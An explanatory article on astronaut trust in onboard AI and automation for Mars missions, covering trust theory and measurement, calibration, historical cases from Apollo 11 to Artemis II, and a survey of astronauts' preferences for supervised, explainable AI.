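# Crew trust in AI decision-making on long space missions

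## What does it mean for a crew to trust an AI, and why does distance from Earth matter?

Astronauts near Earth work with a large staff of engineers and doctors by radio. Radio messages will take much longer to reach a crew bound for Mars, so researchers are developing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could diagnose faults, recommend treatments and sometimes act before a human does. Crew trust in these systems is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns when astronauts follow or reject the advice of onboard software, and whether they are right to do so.

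Suppose carbon dioxide starts to rise in the cabin of a ship near Mars, a fault researchers have also staged for simulated crews on Earth. The unit that removes the gas may have failed, a valve may have stuck, or the sensor may be wrong. The onboard AI names a cause and recommends a repair. The crew can ask Earth, but the signal may take up to 44 minutes to get there and back, not counting the time people on the ground need to think. Until an answer arrives, the crew has its own training, the instrument readings and the AI's advice.

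### What mission control does, and what distance takes away

The crew of the International Space Station (ISS) faced a comparable alarm on January 14, 2015. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) uses the case to think through a Mars voyage. The station's warning system reported that toxic ammonia might be leaking into a module. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew isolated itself in the Russian segment. These steps made the station safe, but the diagnosis came from controllers in Houston, who noticed that the signs they would expect from a real leak were missing and traced the alarm to a false indication from a data-handling unit. Switching the unit off and on cleared the fault, and air measurements found no ammonia.

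As a crew travels farther from Earth, it loses the immediate help of ground control. NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025) describes ground control as an extended crew that manages objectives and responds to anomalies, meaning spacecraft behaviour outside the expected range. For Mars, it gives communication delays of up to 22 minutes one way and blackouts of up to three weeks. The delay depends on the ship's position, and *Mars Communications Disruption and Delay* (Chappell, Chai and Rucker, 2024) points out that the overall pattern of delays and disruptions varies with the trajectory planners choose.

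The long blackouts come at superior conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars. Controllers of robotic missions stop sending commands for those weeks because a command that arrives incomplete could endanger a spacecraft, as JPL's *Mars in a Minute* explains. They leave the spacecraft a simple list of tasks, but such a list would not be enough for a human crew with a failing life-support system. *Lagrange-Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth-Mars Communications Outages* examines how relay satellites might prevent the blackout. They could not shorten the delay, though, because radio already travels at the speed of light.

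*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* examines anomalies from the ISS and Apollo and concludes that even a delay of seconds to a minute impairs the ground's ability to oversee and guide a crew in real time. The experimental evidence is limited. Of the 52 studies Karasinski (2025) coded for NASA, only 15 were both relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of delay, and only four of those tested a remedy.

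The NASA Engineering and Safety Center built four models to help estimate how many people a ship would need to do the work of ground control. One moved the ground's planned and unplanned tasks onto a crew during a nine-month transit, and predicted that the ship would need more than six people to match the working hours of a four-person station crew. Another covered operating a robotic arm, which may take two people under manual control. A third covered spacewalks on the Martian surface with support from crewmates in orbit. *Assessing the Number of Crew for Mars Against Trade Space Parameters* (Dempsey, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) reports that one astronaut doing the work of three flight controllers would average 42 on a workload scale where anything above 40 is unacceptably high, and 52 if a single complex problem came up.

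The fourth model, which concerns expertise, bears most directly on AI. Based on the station's history, NASA estimates a more than 99% chance that a Mars transit will have at least one unforeseen failure that leaves little time to respond and could kill the crew or end the mission. When the analysts assumed that the crew would respond successfully 90%, 95% or 98% of the time, the estimated likelihood of losing the crew or the mission stayed above 1%, which NASA classes as very high. It fell below 0.1% only when they assumed a success rate of 99.985%.

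A rough calculation shows why the standard is so high. If such failures occur independently and at a steady average rate, a 99% chance of at least one per transit implies an average of about 4.6. A crew that handles each failure correctly 98% of the time would then have roughly a 9% chance of mishandling at least one. At 99.985%, the chance is about 0.07%.

These are model outputs based on a station in low Earth orbit, which differs from any Mars ship. Dempsey and colleagues call a station spacewalk an imperfect stand-in for one on Mars, and they decline to recommend a crew size. They also note that software may take over some of the support tasks. AI could do this work, but a crew that depends on an AI for its diagnoses is also exposed to any AI errors it doesn't catch.

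### Automation, autonomy and AI

Automation, autonomy and AI are overlapping terms that engineers use for this software. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) quotes NASA's definition of automation as the operation of a system by a pre-planned set of instructions. Autonomy is a system's capacity to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AI as the simulation of human intelligence by computers, including learning and reasoning. The paper distinguishes AI from older automation by AI's ability to handle uncertainty and make decisions in situations that no fixed rule covers.

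A system's intelligence and its authority are therefore separate matters. The software that stopped the station's ventilation in 2015 needed almost no intelligence, but it acted without waiting for anyone. An AI that diagnoses the carbon dioxide fault and then waits for the crew to approve a repair may be far more sophisticated and have almost no authority. The crew needs to trust the software not to act wrongly and the AI to give sound advice.

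### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Most later work uses this definition, which applies only when the person depends on the system and something is at risk.

Reliance is what a person does, such as following the AI's advice or leaving the system in control. Other theorists have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of relying, but Lee and See argue against both definitions. They argue that beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An astronaut may trust the AI and still do a job by hand because setting up the software would take longer. Another, with three alarms sounding, may follow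 advice she doubts because she has no time to check it. Hobbs and colleagues note that operators under very heavy workload tend to rely on an automated assistant even when they do not trust it. In both cases, the astronaut's behaviour alone would give a misleading picture of her trust in the AI.

A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs and behaves in a given situation, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Hobbs and colleagues tie it to the authority people have given the system and the consequences of what it might do, so the same diagnostic program could be trustworthy as an adviser but not as the system that shuts a hatch.

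Lee and See name three kinds of information on which a crew could base its trust: performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the crew is using it as they intended). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A Mars crew will have only a short record of how well the system handles dangerous failures, because such failures are rare for any one crew. The crew will therefore have to rely more on understanding how the system reaches its answers and what its designers meant it to do.

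Trust also varies from person to person and from hour to hour. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in automation*, examined 127 studies from 101 papers and sorted this variation into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is the general tendency to trust machines that a person brings along. Research has linked it to culture, age and personality, but Hobbs and colleagues call the evidence very limited.
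- Situational trust depends on the setting and on the person's state of mind, including workload.
- Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system, and from its reputation before that experience begins. Experts in the task that the software performs may start out trusting it less.

A voyage of many months gives a crew plenty of time to develop learned trust in an AI, but that trust is based mostly on routine work. If the AI has kept a flawless inventory since launch, the crew still has little evidence that it can diagnose an ammonia leak. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trusting each function of a system separately, and a Mars crew would need a good deal of it.

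### The Jian scale

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it, and the questionnaire they use most often is the Jian scale. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how it was developed. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words related to trust and added more of their own. Another 120 people rated a revised list of 96 words, and a further group compared 30 of those in pairs for similarity. The team then sorted the words into clusters and used these to write the scale's 12 statements.

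Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves underhandedly, its action will have a harmful outcome, the respondent is suspicious of it, and the respondent is wary of it. The other seven express trust and cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, whether the respondent can trust the system, and familiarity with it.

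To get a single score, researchers reverse the five distrust ratings (a 3 becomes a 5) and average all 12. This assumes that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. The Jian team had found that the more closely people associated a word with trust, the less they associated it with distrust, with correlations of about −0.95, but those people were rating words rather than a particular machine. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the assumption on 1,485 people, who each watched one video of an AI behaving well and one of an AI behaving badly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers clearly better than a model with one factor, though it still fell short on one standard measure of fit. The researchers recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

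An astronaut who answers 4 to every statement gets a single score of 4, and so does one who rates every trust statement 5 and whose distrust ratings average 5.4. A flight surgeon would want to distinguish the first astronaut, who is indifferent, from the second, who is torn between trust and distrust.

Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), in its entry *Trust in Automation*, gave the original development work on the Jian team's scale 46% on their checklist, because it never defined trust and reported no test of the finished scale's reliability or validity. The Jian team had itself written that the scale still needed validation. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) has since provided some, from two experiments in which 540 people read short accounts of AI applications. Scores were higher for systems that performed well or acted with integrity, and they predicted whether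 readers intended to use the system. However, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that the scale's wording skews answers toward the positive.

So the scale can probably detect that one group of people trusts a system more than another does. It cannot show what either group would do in an emergency, because it measures an attitude, and the people in these validation studies were watching videos or reading stories with nothing at stake. It also cannot show whether the system deserves that trust. A crew could give a faulty AI 6.5 out of 7, and the score alone would not reveal the fault.

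### Calibrated trust

For that reason most researchers aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness, so that people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Overtrust means relying on a system where it is unfit. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Undertrust means refusing a system where it would do better than the person. In Lee and See's example, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought.

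How often a crew follows the advice does not show which of these is happening. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and the crew accepts 76 of the right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The crew has followed 92% of the advice, but it barely told good advice from bad, accepting 95% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones. Four of the eight recommendations it rejected were correct. The table compares this crew with three others that receive the same advice, and counts a decision as sound if the crew accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

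| Crew | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Advice followed | Sound decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew in the example | 76 | 16 | 92% | 80 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Tells good from bad | 76 | 4 | 80% | 92 |

The crew in the example deliberates but does no better than one that accepts everything. The crew that accepts at random seems calibrated, because its acceptance rate exactly matches the AI's accuracy, but it does worst of all. It lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the precision with which trust separates different levels of capability. The table also counts all errors equally, but on a spacecraft one wrong diagnosis of a leak could outweigh dozens of sound decisions about storage.

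Benk and Sokol (2026) question calibration as the goal in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, arguing that researchers have applied it well beyond the problems it suits. They distinguish small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are well defined, from large-world problems, where some of these are unknown or even unknowable. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming, and an AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The advice was correct and the trust in it was well placed, but that doesn't settle whether the hiker decided well, because the length of the path was only one of the things that mattered. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes that someone can mark each answer right or wrong, that the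 standard for doing so doesn't change while the person consults the AI, and that everyone already agrees on the aims and the options.

The carbon dioxide fault mostly meets those conditions, because the ship has a finite number of parts and the crew can check whether the level falls after the repair. Deciding whether to use the last spare fan with a year still to go is a different kind of problem. NASA's unforeseen failures, for which the crew will often have no procedure, may well be more like the fan decision, so the objection applies to some of the moments that matter most.

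Still, Benk and Sokol accept that calibration works for well-defined problems, and they do not say that trust is irrelevant. They also concede a problem with their alternative of judging a decision by how people reached it, since few would call the hiker's choice a success. Calibration also matters because large decisions aboard a ship rest on small factual claims that the crew must accept or reject, such as whether a valve has stuck or how many hours of breathable air remain. Instruments can later confirm many of these claims. A crew that cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones about them will not decide well about the spare fan either, however carefully it frames the choice.

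## When have crews let machines decide in flight, and when have they taken over?

Astronauts have shared control with software since the 1960s, nearly all of it conventional flight software rather than AI. Their choices about when to rely on it give some idea of when a crew will rely on an onboard AI. Crews have let the software fly most of a mission and have tended to take over near the end, in the last few hundred feet above the Moon or the last minutes before a runway landing. Manual control can fail, as it did in 1997 when a cosmonaut steering a cargo ship by remote control flew it into the space station Mir and punctured its hull.

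### Apollo 11

On July 20, 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended toward the Moon while a guidance computer calculated the lander's position, steered the craft and set the engine's thrust. They monitored the computer mainly through a small panel with a keypad, three five-digit readouts and a few two-digit codes. A little over five minutes after ignition, a warning light came on, and Aldrin called up the code 1202. The code meant that the computer had more work than it could finish in time, but it did not show why. Armstrong asked Houston what to make of it.

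Houston took half a minute to answer. Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer, had recently helped review the computer's alarms. The reviewers had judged that a landing could continue through a 1202 alarm unless it came too often or the lander strayed from its path. Two specialists in a back room agreed with Bales, and Houston told the crew to go on.

Mission control did not yet know the cause. The crew had switched on the rendezvous radar, as their checklist required, so it would be ready if they had to abort. An electrical mismatch between the radar and the computer was producing many meaningless signals, and processing them took about 13% of the computer's time. Once the computer was also handling landing-radar data and a display Aldrin had requested, it had at most 10% of its time to spare.

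The landing survived because engineers had designed the software to run jobs in order of priority and to restart when the computer had no room for another. After a restart, the computer resumed the essential jobs where they had left off and dropped the rest, including Aldrin's display. He noticed that the alarm seemed to come up when that display was on. It was partly luck that restarting relieved the overload, since engineers had added the feature mainly to guard against hardware trouble such as a power interruption.

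The crew also had evidence, independent of the alarm codes, that the guidance system was working. The flight plan called for the engine to throttle down 6 minutes and 24 seconds after ignition, and a malfunctioning guidance system would probably have done this at the wrong time. The engine throttled down almost exactly on time, and both men sounded delighted.

But the alarms distracted the crew. Three more came within 40 seconds as the lander neared the surface. In its Apollo 11 mission report, NASA notes that the alarms recurred for more than four minutes and at times kept the crew from monitoring the computer's display. Armstrong said afterwards that they would normally have been studying the landing site by then. Instead they were looking mostly inside the cockpit, clearing alarms and making sure they could continue.

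When Armstrong did look out, he saw that the computer was taking them into a field of boulders around a large crater. The computer was steering correctly toward its target, but it could not detect rocks. At about 650 feet he took control of the lander's attitude, flew past the boulders and landed two and a half minutes later. According to the NASA report, he had tested the manual controls in pitch and roll shortly before, then returned to automatic flight, so he already knew they worked.

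Armstrong took over only part of the flying during the Apollo 11 landing, though popular accounts often describe it as a landing by hand. He tilted the lander with a joystick, and the autopilot held whatever angle he left it at. He chose a rate of descent with a switch, and the computer adjusted the engine to maintain it.

The computer was controlling the throttle less well than anyone realized. Months later, an engineer at Grumman, which built the lander, reviewed the flight data and found that the engine's thrust had swung by about 25% during the final phase of both Apollo 11 and Apollo 12. The throttle program was only marginally stable because programmers had worked from incorrect data about the engine. Outdated information had also caused a problem on an uncrewed test in January 1968, when the software shut the engine down seconds after ignition because thrust was building too slowly.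 Engineers had changed when fuel would reach the engine, and nobody had told the programmers.

A serious flaw had thus gone undiscovered through two successful landings. A crew that judges software only by whether the last flight ended well could easily miss a flaw like this, which showed up in the recorded data but not in the outcome.

Apollo 11 also depended on many people on Earth. A crew landing on Mars could not have waited for Houston to decide whether the alarm was safe to ignore. The reviewers' work before launch would still have helped, because the crew could have carried a list of survivable alarms. Finding the cause without help from Earth would have been harder. George Silver, a guidance specialist watching on television at home, remembered seeing the radar cause similar trouble during ground tests of another lander. His explanation reached Houston the next morning, less than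 an hour before Armstrong and Aldrin lifted off from the Moon. An onboard AI could have linked the alarm to those tests only if someone had recorded them and loaded the records aboard.

### The Space Shuttle's automatic landing system

Shuttle crews let software fly most of the return from orbit, when the vehicle was moving at many times the speed of sound, but they landed by hand until the program ended in 2011. They kept landing by hand largely because of a test on the third flight, STS-3, in March 1982.

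The commander, Jack Lousma, was to let the automatic system fly the final approach, then take over just before touchdown, because programmers had not yet written the software for the landing itself. He lined the Shuttle up by hand, set its speed at exactly 285 knots and engaged the system at about 15,000 feet. In *Edited Oral History Transcript* (2010), Lousma recalled that the airspeed was never steady after that.

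First the speedbrakes, panels on the tail that slow the Shuttle by adding drag, closed and let it accelerate. Lousma was about to take control of them when he felt them open. They then slowed the Shuttle too much, and the low speed triggered a software rule that closed them completely at 4,000 feet. A pilot would normally have closed them at 2,500 feet. The Shuttle gained speed through the pull-up that followed and was still going too fast when Lousma took control at 150 to 200 feet.

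Lousma landed faster than planned but within the vehicle's limits. The nose then started to drop too early, and when he tried to hold it up, it rose sharply before he could bring it down. Engineers later blamed an instability in the control software. Lousma did not think he had been in danger, and he regarded the flight as a test that had served its purpose.

Lousma had good reason to expect better. The commander of the previous flight had used the automatic system for an earlier part of the approach and told him that it seemed to work. In training, the simulators had adjusted the speedbrakes in small steps, much as a pilot would. Lousma concluded that the simulators were not running the software that flew on the Shuttle, despite a long-standing requirement that they do so.

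NASA then stopped developing the system, and Lousma gives two reasons. First, the Shuttle landed as a glider and had only one attempt, so engineers could not certify its system the way regulators certify those of airliners, which can climb away and try again if an automatic landing goes wrong. Second, a pilot needs time to go from watching to flying, and a failure a few seconds before touchdown would leave almost none.

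In a 1992 entry in a lessons database, however, NASA's Kennedy Space Center recommended developing and certifying a complete automatic landing system, which it predicted would significantly reduce risk. NASA was planning longer flights at the time, and the entry, reproduced in SpaceRef's *NASA Lessons Learned* (2003), raised the possibility that a Shuttle might have to return without its crew's help.

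The SpaceRef entry also gives a different account of STS-3. It puts the takeover at 125 feet, states that the Shuttle had the right energy and path at that moment, and attributes the trouble to the pilot's difficulty in getting "into the loop". Lousma was better placed to know what happened, but he was speaking 28 years later about his own landing. The entry is a short summary without flight data. Lousma's account is more convincing on the speedbrakes because he describes the sequence in detail, including the software condition that closed them.

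The two accounts agree that a pilot should not have to take over in the last seconds. This could support either a fully manual approach or a fully automatic landing. The Soviet shuttle Buran landed automatically with nobody aboard in 1988, so automatic landing was possible. But one success cannot show how often such a system would fail, and the failure rate was critical because a crew would be aboard with no second attempt.

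### The collision with Mir

Progress cargo ships normally docked with Mir automatically, using a radar system called Kurs. Kurs came from Ukraine, and NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that it became too expensive for the Russian program after the Soviet Union broke up. Russian controllers wanted to rely more on the backup, Toru, which let a cosmonaut inside the station steer the cargo ship by remote control while watching pictures from the ship's camera.

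The human-factors analysis *Collision in Space* reports that cosmonauts had used Toru only within about 200 metres of the station before March 1997, when controllers had the commander, Vasili Tsibliev, try it from 8 kilometres. He got no picture on his monitor and had to steer the ship away with the help of crewmates looking out of the windows. The crew guessed that it missed Mir by between 30 and 200 metres.

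Controllers suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the video, so they had the radar switched off for a second attempt on June 25, which also left the crew without readings of distance and speed. When Tsibliev took control, the ship was approaching at an estimated 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. He could judge its speed only by how quickly the image of Mir grew on his screen. Even in good conditions, the smallest change in speed a person could detect this way is about 5%, and conditions were poor.

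Tsibliev recalled in NASA's history of the Shuttle-Mir program that the station was hard to distinguish from the clouds below it. His American crewmate Michael Foale added that the station's image changed size too slowly to show that the ship was approaching too fast. Tsibliev recognized the problem when the ship was about 250 metres away and braked roughly a minute before impact. The ship hit the station's Spektr module at about 3 metres per second.

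Mir began to lose air, and the crew had an estimated 28 minutes before they would have to abandon the station. Flight engineer Aleksandr Lazutkin had seen the impact through a window, so they knew which module to seal. They cut and disconnected the cables through its hatch and closed the hatch about 11 minutes after the collision. By then the station was spinning without power or working instruments. Foale held his thumb up against the stars to estimate the rate of spin, the crew radioed the figure to Moscow, and controllers fired the engines to stop the spin.

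One pilot's error seems too simple an explanation for the collision. Tsibliev had a reputation as one of the best Toru operators, and *Collision in Space* lists many things that were working against him. He had not trained on a simulator for four months because there was none aboard. He had two days of rest in that time, amid a fire, coolant leaks and power failures. Controllers had told him to save fuel, which discouraged braking, and his pay depended partly on completing planned tasks.

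Other cosmonauts later tried a similar approach in simulators. Some missed the docking target and some hit the station. Only one braked successfully, and according to a Russian official he did so partly by ignoring the instructions. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the simulations made the cargo ship harder to control than the real one probably was. Other simulations indicated that the ship would often have missed Mir if Tsibliev had done something different at the end, or nothing.

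Controllers had turned off the automatic system that day, although it had not failed, and this also cut off the measurements that a human pilot needed just as much. A Mars crew could end up in a similar position if its fallback is to work without the AI but it needs the AI to make raw sensor data readable. Lack of practice would also be a problem. Tsibliev had gone four months without a simulator session, and a transit to Mars may last nine months.

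### Crew Dragon and Starliner

SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule was designed to dock automatically, with manual flying as a backup. An uncrewed Crew Dragon docked with the International Space Station in March 2019. When Doug Hurley and Bob Behnken made the first crewed flight in May 2020, Hurley flew the capsule through its touchscreens in two short tests, the second about 220 metres from the station. He then handed control back to the automatic system, which completed the docking. Hurley tried the backup while nothing was wrong and, unlike Tsibliev, had plenty of room to stop.

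Later Dragon crews have normally watched while the automatic system docked the capsule. This is good evidence that they rely on the system, but not necessarily that they trust it. NASA and SpaceX write the flight rules, and an astronaut who follows them may have more confidence in the people who tested the capsule than in its software.

As Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the space station in Boeing's Starliner on June 6, 2024, the flight software stopped using five of the capsule's small manoeuvring thrusters because their performance had fallen outside the expected range. Wilmore took manual control, but he could not make up for the missing thrust, and the capsule could no longer move and turn freely in every direction.

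The software had shut down thrusters the capsule might have needed, and the pilot kept the capsule as steady as the remaining ones allowed. Controllers in Houston then asked him to let go of the controls while they reset and test-fired the thrusters. Four of the five came back, which was enough to continue, and the automatic system docked the capsule. A Mars crew would have to restore thrusters itself, or have an AI that could help.

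Engineers spent that summer trying to establish whether the thrusters would work reliably on the way home. They could not answer the question to NASA's satisfaction, so in September the agency brought Starliner back without a crew. It landed safely under automatic control, and Wilmore and Williams returned on a Crew Dragon the following March. The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, because a capsule with, say, a 5% chance of failure would land safely 19 times out of 20 and still be far too dangerous for a crew with another way home.

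### Artemis II

NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 in Orion, a capsule that flies itself most of the time. Peters notes in *How To Fly Orion* that the capsule had already spent 25.5 days in space without a crew on Artemis I. According to NASA, software normally performs manoeuvres such as the big engine burns, and the astronauts flew the capsule manually to test how it handled.

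The main test began about three hours after launch on April 1. Commander Reid Wiseman and pilot Victor Glover spent about 70 minutes making controlled approaches to the rocket's detached upper stage and retreats from it. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* records that Orion then backed away with an automated burn. Glover had a far better view than Tsibliev did on Mir. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* quotes him telling mission control that he could see very small motions when the docking camera's zoom was set correctly. He also found the capsule's movements tight and well balanced.

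Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took the controls later in the flight and spent 41 minutes comparing two thruster modes, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*. One mode allowed six degrees of freedom (movement along three axes and rotation about them), and the other allowed three. Mission planners had scheduled Wiseman and Glover to repeat the exercise on flight day 8 so that engineers could compare different people's impressions of how the capsule handled.

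The crew did this to test Orion, not to overrule a machine. According to Aerospace America, Glover told reporters before the flight that the crew would check whether Orion's flying qualities suited more complex missions, such as docking with a lunar lander. NASA (2026) describes the results as data and experience that engineers could not readily get on the ground. As Lousma's surprise on STS-3 shows, a crew can learn in a simulator to trust a vehicle that differs from the one it will fly. A rehearsal in space, at a safe distance and with no fault to deal with, can reveal the difference.

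The Artemis II capsule relied on established flight-control systems, as Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* points out, and AI did not command any part of the flight. Popular accounts often mistake the mission for a test of AI. NASA uses generative AI in the Artemis program for work on the ground. In TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*, Kevin Murphy, the agency's acting chief AI officer, describes tools that search technical documents, requirements and telemetry, and others under development for managing risk and checking engineering compliance. Murphy insists that humans have the final say in settings such as space and medicine.

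We can learn only a limited amount about trust in AI from Artemis II, because engineers know what a departure burn should do. They can specify its direction and duration, simulate it thousands of times, and compare the result with the plan. A crew can make the same comparison in flight, as Armstrong and Aldrin did when their engine throttled down on schedule. When an AI diagnoses an unfamiliar fault, nobody has specified the answer in advance, and the crew may have no timetable or target to compare it with.

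Across these flights, crews left automation in charge most readily when it had flown before, when they could see what it was doing, and when they had a tested fallback. Crew Dragon met all three conditions. The Shuttle's approach system had little flight history, and its crew had almost no time to use their fallback. However, there are only a few cases, and well-run programs tend to meet all three conditions together, so it isn't possible to tell which matters most. The crews were also highly trained test pilots and career cosmonauts, flying close enough to Earth to get help within seconds or minutes.

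### AI assistants aboard stations

Crews have used decision aids and AI assistants in flight when much less was at stake. In 2014 and 2015, NASA tested a decision aid on the International Space Station as part of its work on autonomous operations, which aims to let crews run their spacecraft without constant help from the ground. Over about seven months, astronauts took responsibility for the crew's laptops and a device that analyses the station's drinking water for organic carbon, both of which controllers in Houston normally manage. Software monitored both, alerted the astronauts to problems and helped them find the right procedure.

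This is similar to what a Mars crew will need, since the astronauts used software to do flight controllers' work. But the software combined monitoring, planning and procedures that engineers had prepared for those particular systems, so it was very different from a general-purpose AI. Mistakes would also have done little harm. An astronaut who misread an alert about the water analyser could have run the analysis again, and Houston was still available if something went badly wrong. The demonstration is good evidence that crews can take over routine management, but it doesn't show how they would treat the software's advice in an emergency.

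CIMON, a floating, ball-shaped assistant with a face on its screen, reached the station in 2018 and attracted far more publicity. It ran on IBM's Watson system, answered spoken requests and helped with experiments. *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson, 2025) notes that it depended on an internet connection and could not work on its own. Its successor, CIMON 2, could recognize faces and analyse the emotional tone of speech, but it was a narrow system with little ability to adapt.

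Such an assistant would be unsuitable for long missions if it depended on Earth, because a Mars crew would lose it whenever they lost contact with mission control. An aerospace engineer told Bensch and colleagues in an interview that all the assistants tried so far had worked very poorly, citing limited computing power and speech recognition that had to be trained for each voice. This is one person's judgement of several systems, not a measurement of CIMON, but it suggests that low trust in these early assistants may have been well calibrated.

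Other projects have produced even less evidence about crews. Amazon's Alexa flew around the Moon on Artemis I as a technology demonstration, but no astronauts were aboard to use it. Researchers have been testing another assistant, AI4U, under simulated Mars conditions and aim to send it to the station. Bensch and colleagues write that, as of 2025, nobody had validated it in real operations.

In July 2025 the crew of China's Tiangong station began using Wukong AI, an assistant built on a Chinese open-source language model and supplied with documents about human spaceflight. One part runs on the station and another on the ground. Astronauts can ask it about procedures, planning and faults, and its developers also intend it to offer psychological support. The crew used it while preparing for a spacewalk that August.

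Wukong's onboard component makes it a better precedent for Mars than CIMON, at least in principle. Public information about Wukong comes mostly from Chinese state media, which have described its functions but given no figures for how often its answers were right or how often the crew rejected them. Like CIMON, it advises the astronauts and does not fly the station. No space agency has yet reported a crew relying on an AI's diagnosis when their lives depended on it.

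## What do astronauts say they want from an onboard AI?

In studies so far, most of the astronauts and simulated crew members asked have said they want an onboard AI to be a supervised assistant that explains its decisions and almost never makes a mistake. The most detailed figures come from a doctoral survey at Colorado State University, reported in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026). Anderson sent a web questionnaire to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its office of analogue astronauts, who live and work in simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-seven people began the survey and 25 finished it between June 11 and July 29, 2025.

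Seventeen of the 27 participants had experience as analogue astronauts, and eight had flown in space. Eighteen were somewhat familiar with AI, and 15 had used AI or automation in high-stakes situations. Anderson expected them to want humans, rather than an AI, to control the override and respond to emergencies. Her results fit that expectation, but they are counts and percentages, not a formal test of it.

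### Four scenarios

The core of the survey was a set of four situations aboard a ship:

- **Life support:** The AI sets the cabin's temperature, pressure and humidity, and rations food and water.
- **Routine tasks:** The AI checks propellant, trajectory and equipment, and looks over the inside and outside of the ship for problems.
- **A fault with a working backup:** Carbon dioxide rises because the main scrubber, the unit that removes it, has malfunctioned. The backup scrubber is running, and the AI could help diagnose and repair the main one.
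- **A hull puncture:** A micrometeorite has made a small hole, air is escaping, and the crew could suffocate if nobody acts immediately.

For each one, Anderson asked how much authority the AI should have, how reliable it should be, how fully it should explain itself and whether humans should be able to override it. She also asked how confident people were in their answers.

She describes the scenarios as increasingly severe, but they don't consistently follow that order. Life support comes before routine tasks, although a mistake with cabin pressure could kill a crew and a mistaken equipment check usually would not. The hull puncture is both more dangerous and more urgent than the scrubber fault, so readers cannot tell from the answers whether danger or urgency mattered more to the respondents.

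### What the respondents chose

When Anderson asked about the AI's role in decisions generally, 16 of the 27 chose collaboration between human and AI, and 14 chose human decisions with AI as a tool, so some people must have picked both. Nobody chose a fully autonomous AI. Across the scenarios, the most popular level of authority was "Assistant", in which the AI carries out commands under supervision, though preferences varied somewhat with the situation.

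Respondents who reject an autonomous AI in general might still want some automatic actions, such as a hatch closing by itself when the pressure drops.

Demand for high reliability grew in the later scenarios. In one of them, 92% of respondents (23 of 25) wanted the AI to be at least 99% free of errors. The 99% threshold means little without a definition of what counts as an attempt. An AI that makes 200 routine checks a day with 99% reliability would average two errors a day, which a crew might tolerate if the errors are easy to spot.

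A 99% success rate is probably too low for emergencies. If dangerous, unforeseen failures occur as often as NASA's estimates imply for a Mars transit, a crew and AI that together handled 99% of them correctly would still have about a 4.5% chance of mishandling at least one during the transit. Respondents who chose "99%+" may have meant a much higher figure, but engineers would need hundreds of error-free trials to demonstrate even 99% with confidence.

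Of 25 respondents, 21 (84%) wanted the AI's decisions to be fully explainable, and nearly everyone wanted a human override to always be available. Most said they somewhat trusted AI in high-stakes environments, but few trusted it fully. Most were uncomfortable with an AI making critical decisions without human involvement.

Tolerance for risk depended on the task. Respondents most often said they would accept only minimal risk from AI failures in life support, navigation and emergency response, but more of them would accept moderate or even severe risk in scientific experiments. Anderson suggests that space agencies could therefore try more adaptive AI in science first and build trust from there. This would limit the harm from early mistakes, though a good record with experiments would be weak evidence of how the AI would perform in emergencies.

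One respondent judged the risks by asking whether a wrong action by the AI could injure someone or permanently damage equipment before a human could reasonably stop it. If a person could step in quickly enough, the respondent thought the crew could tolerate more failures. This rule is more useful than a fixed level of risk for each system, because life support includes both slow jobs, such as rationing food, and very fast ones.

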